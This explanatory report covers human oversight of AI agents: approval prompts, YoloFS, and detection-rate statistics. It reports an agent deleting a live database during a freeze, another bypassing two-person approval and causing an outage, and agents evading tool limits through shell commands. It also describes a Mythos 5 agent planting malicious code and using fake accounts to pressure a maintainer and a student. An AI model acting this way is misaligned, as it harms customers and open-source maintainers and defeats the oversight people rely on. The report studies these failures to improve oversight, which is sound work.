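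User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the software approve actions automatically, as many people do in daily use. In 31, the approval prompt did not show what the command would do. Six reports involved both problems. In the other 74 cases of automatic approval, a clearer prompt would have helped only if it had led the user to keep prompts on. Zhong and colleagues argue that people turn prompts off because the prompts are frequent and uninformative.

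The 80 reports, 28% of the total, do not prove that automatic approval is more dangerous than answering prompts. About a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, so roughly a quarter of accidents would happen in such sessions even if answering prompts prevented none. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products and some people may not have mentioned their settings.

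Restrictions that users set in advance can also fail. In 77 reports, a limit on the agent's built-in tools did not apply to shell commands. If the software blocks the agent's delete tool, for example, the agent can run a delete command in the shell instead. A developer who relies on a list of things the agent must never delete needs to know whether the list applies to both the built-in tools and shell commands.

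### A short command that nobody can judge

Suppose an agent is preparing a project and asks to run `python3 setup.py`. This command runs whatever code is in `setup.py`. That code usually installs a package, but it could also delete a folder or send a password to an outside server, and the approval prompt would look the same.

A reviewer who sees only the prompt therefore has a sensitivity $d'$ of zero. Refusing every such command would stop ordinary work as well as the dangerous commands. Opening the file helps if it is short and self-contained, but the file may run other files or download more code.

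Zhong and colleagues therefore built a file system, YoloFS, that lets the command run but keeps its changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user can then review which files changed instead of guessing from the command. The user must still give permission before a program reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a leak.

In 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit the task, so the user would have had to stop them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS matched the ordinary set-up's 99% success rate with fewer interruptions. These results show that people could get better information and fewer prompts, but the tests did not measure how often people would spot the remaining harmful changes.

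### Malicious code that a reviewer refused

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a hacking exercise for AI agents in July 2026. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off some safety filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

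AISI staff supervised the agent, but they did not see the attempt as it happened and had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live. The agents' unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, but staff learned of it only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. They could have stopped the agent at any time, and they ended every run within an hour of finding out.

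The maintainer was dealing with an outside attack and was in a much better position, because the maintainer could inspect the proposed code and it could not enter the project without approval. The maintainer could see that the code was malicious without knowing that an AI agent had written it.

The maintainer also had help from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student. In a Reuters story published by Carrier Management (2026), Demir describes finding the malicious code and posting a public warning. He had no power to reject the code himself. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied with detailed arguments that he was wrong, and he began to doubt himself. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment and used Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. Both checks supported his original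 conclusion, and the maintainer eventually agreed.

Demir succeeded because he tested the code instead of weighing competing explanations. The case also involved a kind of pressure that Anthropic's testers did not face, because nobody argued with them when they refused a command.

Luck also played a part. Demir was looking for projects to improve his résumé after more than 20 internship rejections. No one can know whether the maintainer would have refused the code without his warning. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

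### Invented references that reviewers missed

Reviewers at the consulting firm Deloitte had much more time than someone answering an approval prompt, but they missed faults that a library search would have exposed. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the system behind its welfare compliance rules. The final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long, according to Fortune (2025). It cited two nonexistent books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one on five pages.

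Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that Deloitte used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a court case. The letters describe the AI as a writing aid, not an agent acting on its own, but Deloitte's reviewers had much the same job as someone who checks an agent's finished work.

The invented references looked plausible because they named a real scholar who had written blog posts with similar titles, so a reviewer could find the fault only by looking for the book. Deloitte instructed staff in training to check AI output against its sources. In a letter that the Department of Finance released, the firm wrote that staff had reviewed the output before using it, correcting some errors but missing others. Deloitte (2025) later apologised because "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Staff apparently did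 some checking, but less than the firm required.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had agreed that Deloitte could use AI to analyse computer code, but Deloitte had not told it about using AI for citations. On 1 July, three days before the final report was due, a department official emailed Deloitte about broken links in two footnotes and called them formatting issues. Those two sources may have been real, but an official who knew that AI had completed the citations would have had more reason to ask whether the other sources existed.

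Chris Rudge, an outside researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication and told journalists that the report was full of fabricated references. A specialist can spot such references more easily because an unfamiliar book by a well-known colleague is suspicious. The department asked Deloitte to return its final payment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that the errors did not affect its findings.

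### People who had nothing to approve

In other incidents, the agent acted before anyone could review the action. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 incidents from two public collections. They argue that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up an agent as well as the underlying model.

In one of their examples, from July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company's live database during a freeze on changes. The agent did not ask that company's founder, who would presumably have refused and who found out only afterwards.

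In another case from 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent was fixing a bug and had inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The affected customers had never dealt with the agent and had no way to stop it.

Both organisations had a rule that should have stopped the agent, but the software let the agent act anyway, so more attentive reviewers would not have prevented either accident. Denying an agent permission to delete a database prevents the deletion even if the agent ignores an instruction to freeze changes.

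### Why incidents cannot give a detection rate

Incident reports leave out most of the dangerous actions that reviewers catch, so they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate. A programmer who refuses a bad command usually carries on working without reporting it. The attempt to plant malicious code became widely known because the agent belonged to a government institute that investigated and published what happened. If an ordinary attacker had submitted the same code, the maintainer would probably have closed the request and few people would have heard of it.

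If $H$ is the true detection rate, and $r_{\text{catch}}$ and $r_{\text{miss}}$ are the shares of catches and misses that someone writes up, then on average

$$\frac{\text{catches on record}}{\text{misses on record}} = \frac{H}{1-H} \times \frac{r_{\text{catch}}}{r_{\text{miss}}}$$

Suppose reviewers stop 900 of 1,000 dangerous actions. If people write up one in 100 catches and one in five misses, the record will contain 9 catches and 20 misses, which suggests a detection rate of 31% instead of 90%. If they write up only one in 1,000 catches, the apparent rate falls to about 4%, though reviewers still stop 90% of dangerous actions. Nobody can correct for the real reporting rates because they are unknown.

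Researchers can worsen the imbalance when they choose which incidents to study. Wang and colleagues excluded 52 candidate incidents because the agent had caused no actual failure or harm. That made sense for a study of failures, but the same rule would also exclude a dangerous action that a reviewer stopped in time.

Even publicised failures are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues compared two collections of incidents, counting only those with "agent" in the title. One collection had 20 and the other 16, with only six in both, so together they contained 30 different incidents. If the collections had been compiled independently, the best estimate of the total would be 20 × 16/6, or about 53, leaving about 23 in neither. The true number is probably higher, because both collections rely on media reports and so tend to include the same prominent cases.

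Incident reports add details about how failures happen that a detection rate for Deloitte's reviewers or a count of refused code changes would leave out. Deloitte's client had never learned about the AI-written citations, and in the code case an agent had used fake accounts to argue with a student. These details also point to different remedies, which are telling clients where AI was used in the first case and testing suspicious code independently in the second.

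Wang and colleagues found that incident reports rarely give consistent information about which actions needed approval or what an agent could do in the background. Without this information, an organisation that has lost a database may not be able to tell whether someone approved the deletion without reading the prompt, approved it because the prompt was unclear, or never saw a prompt.
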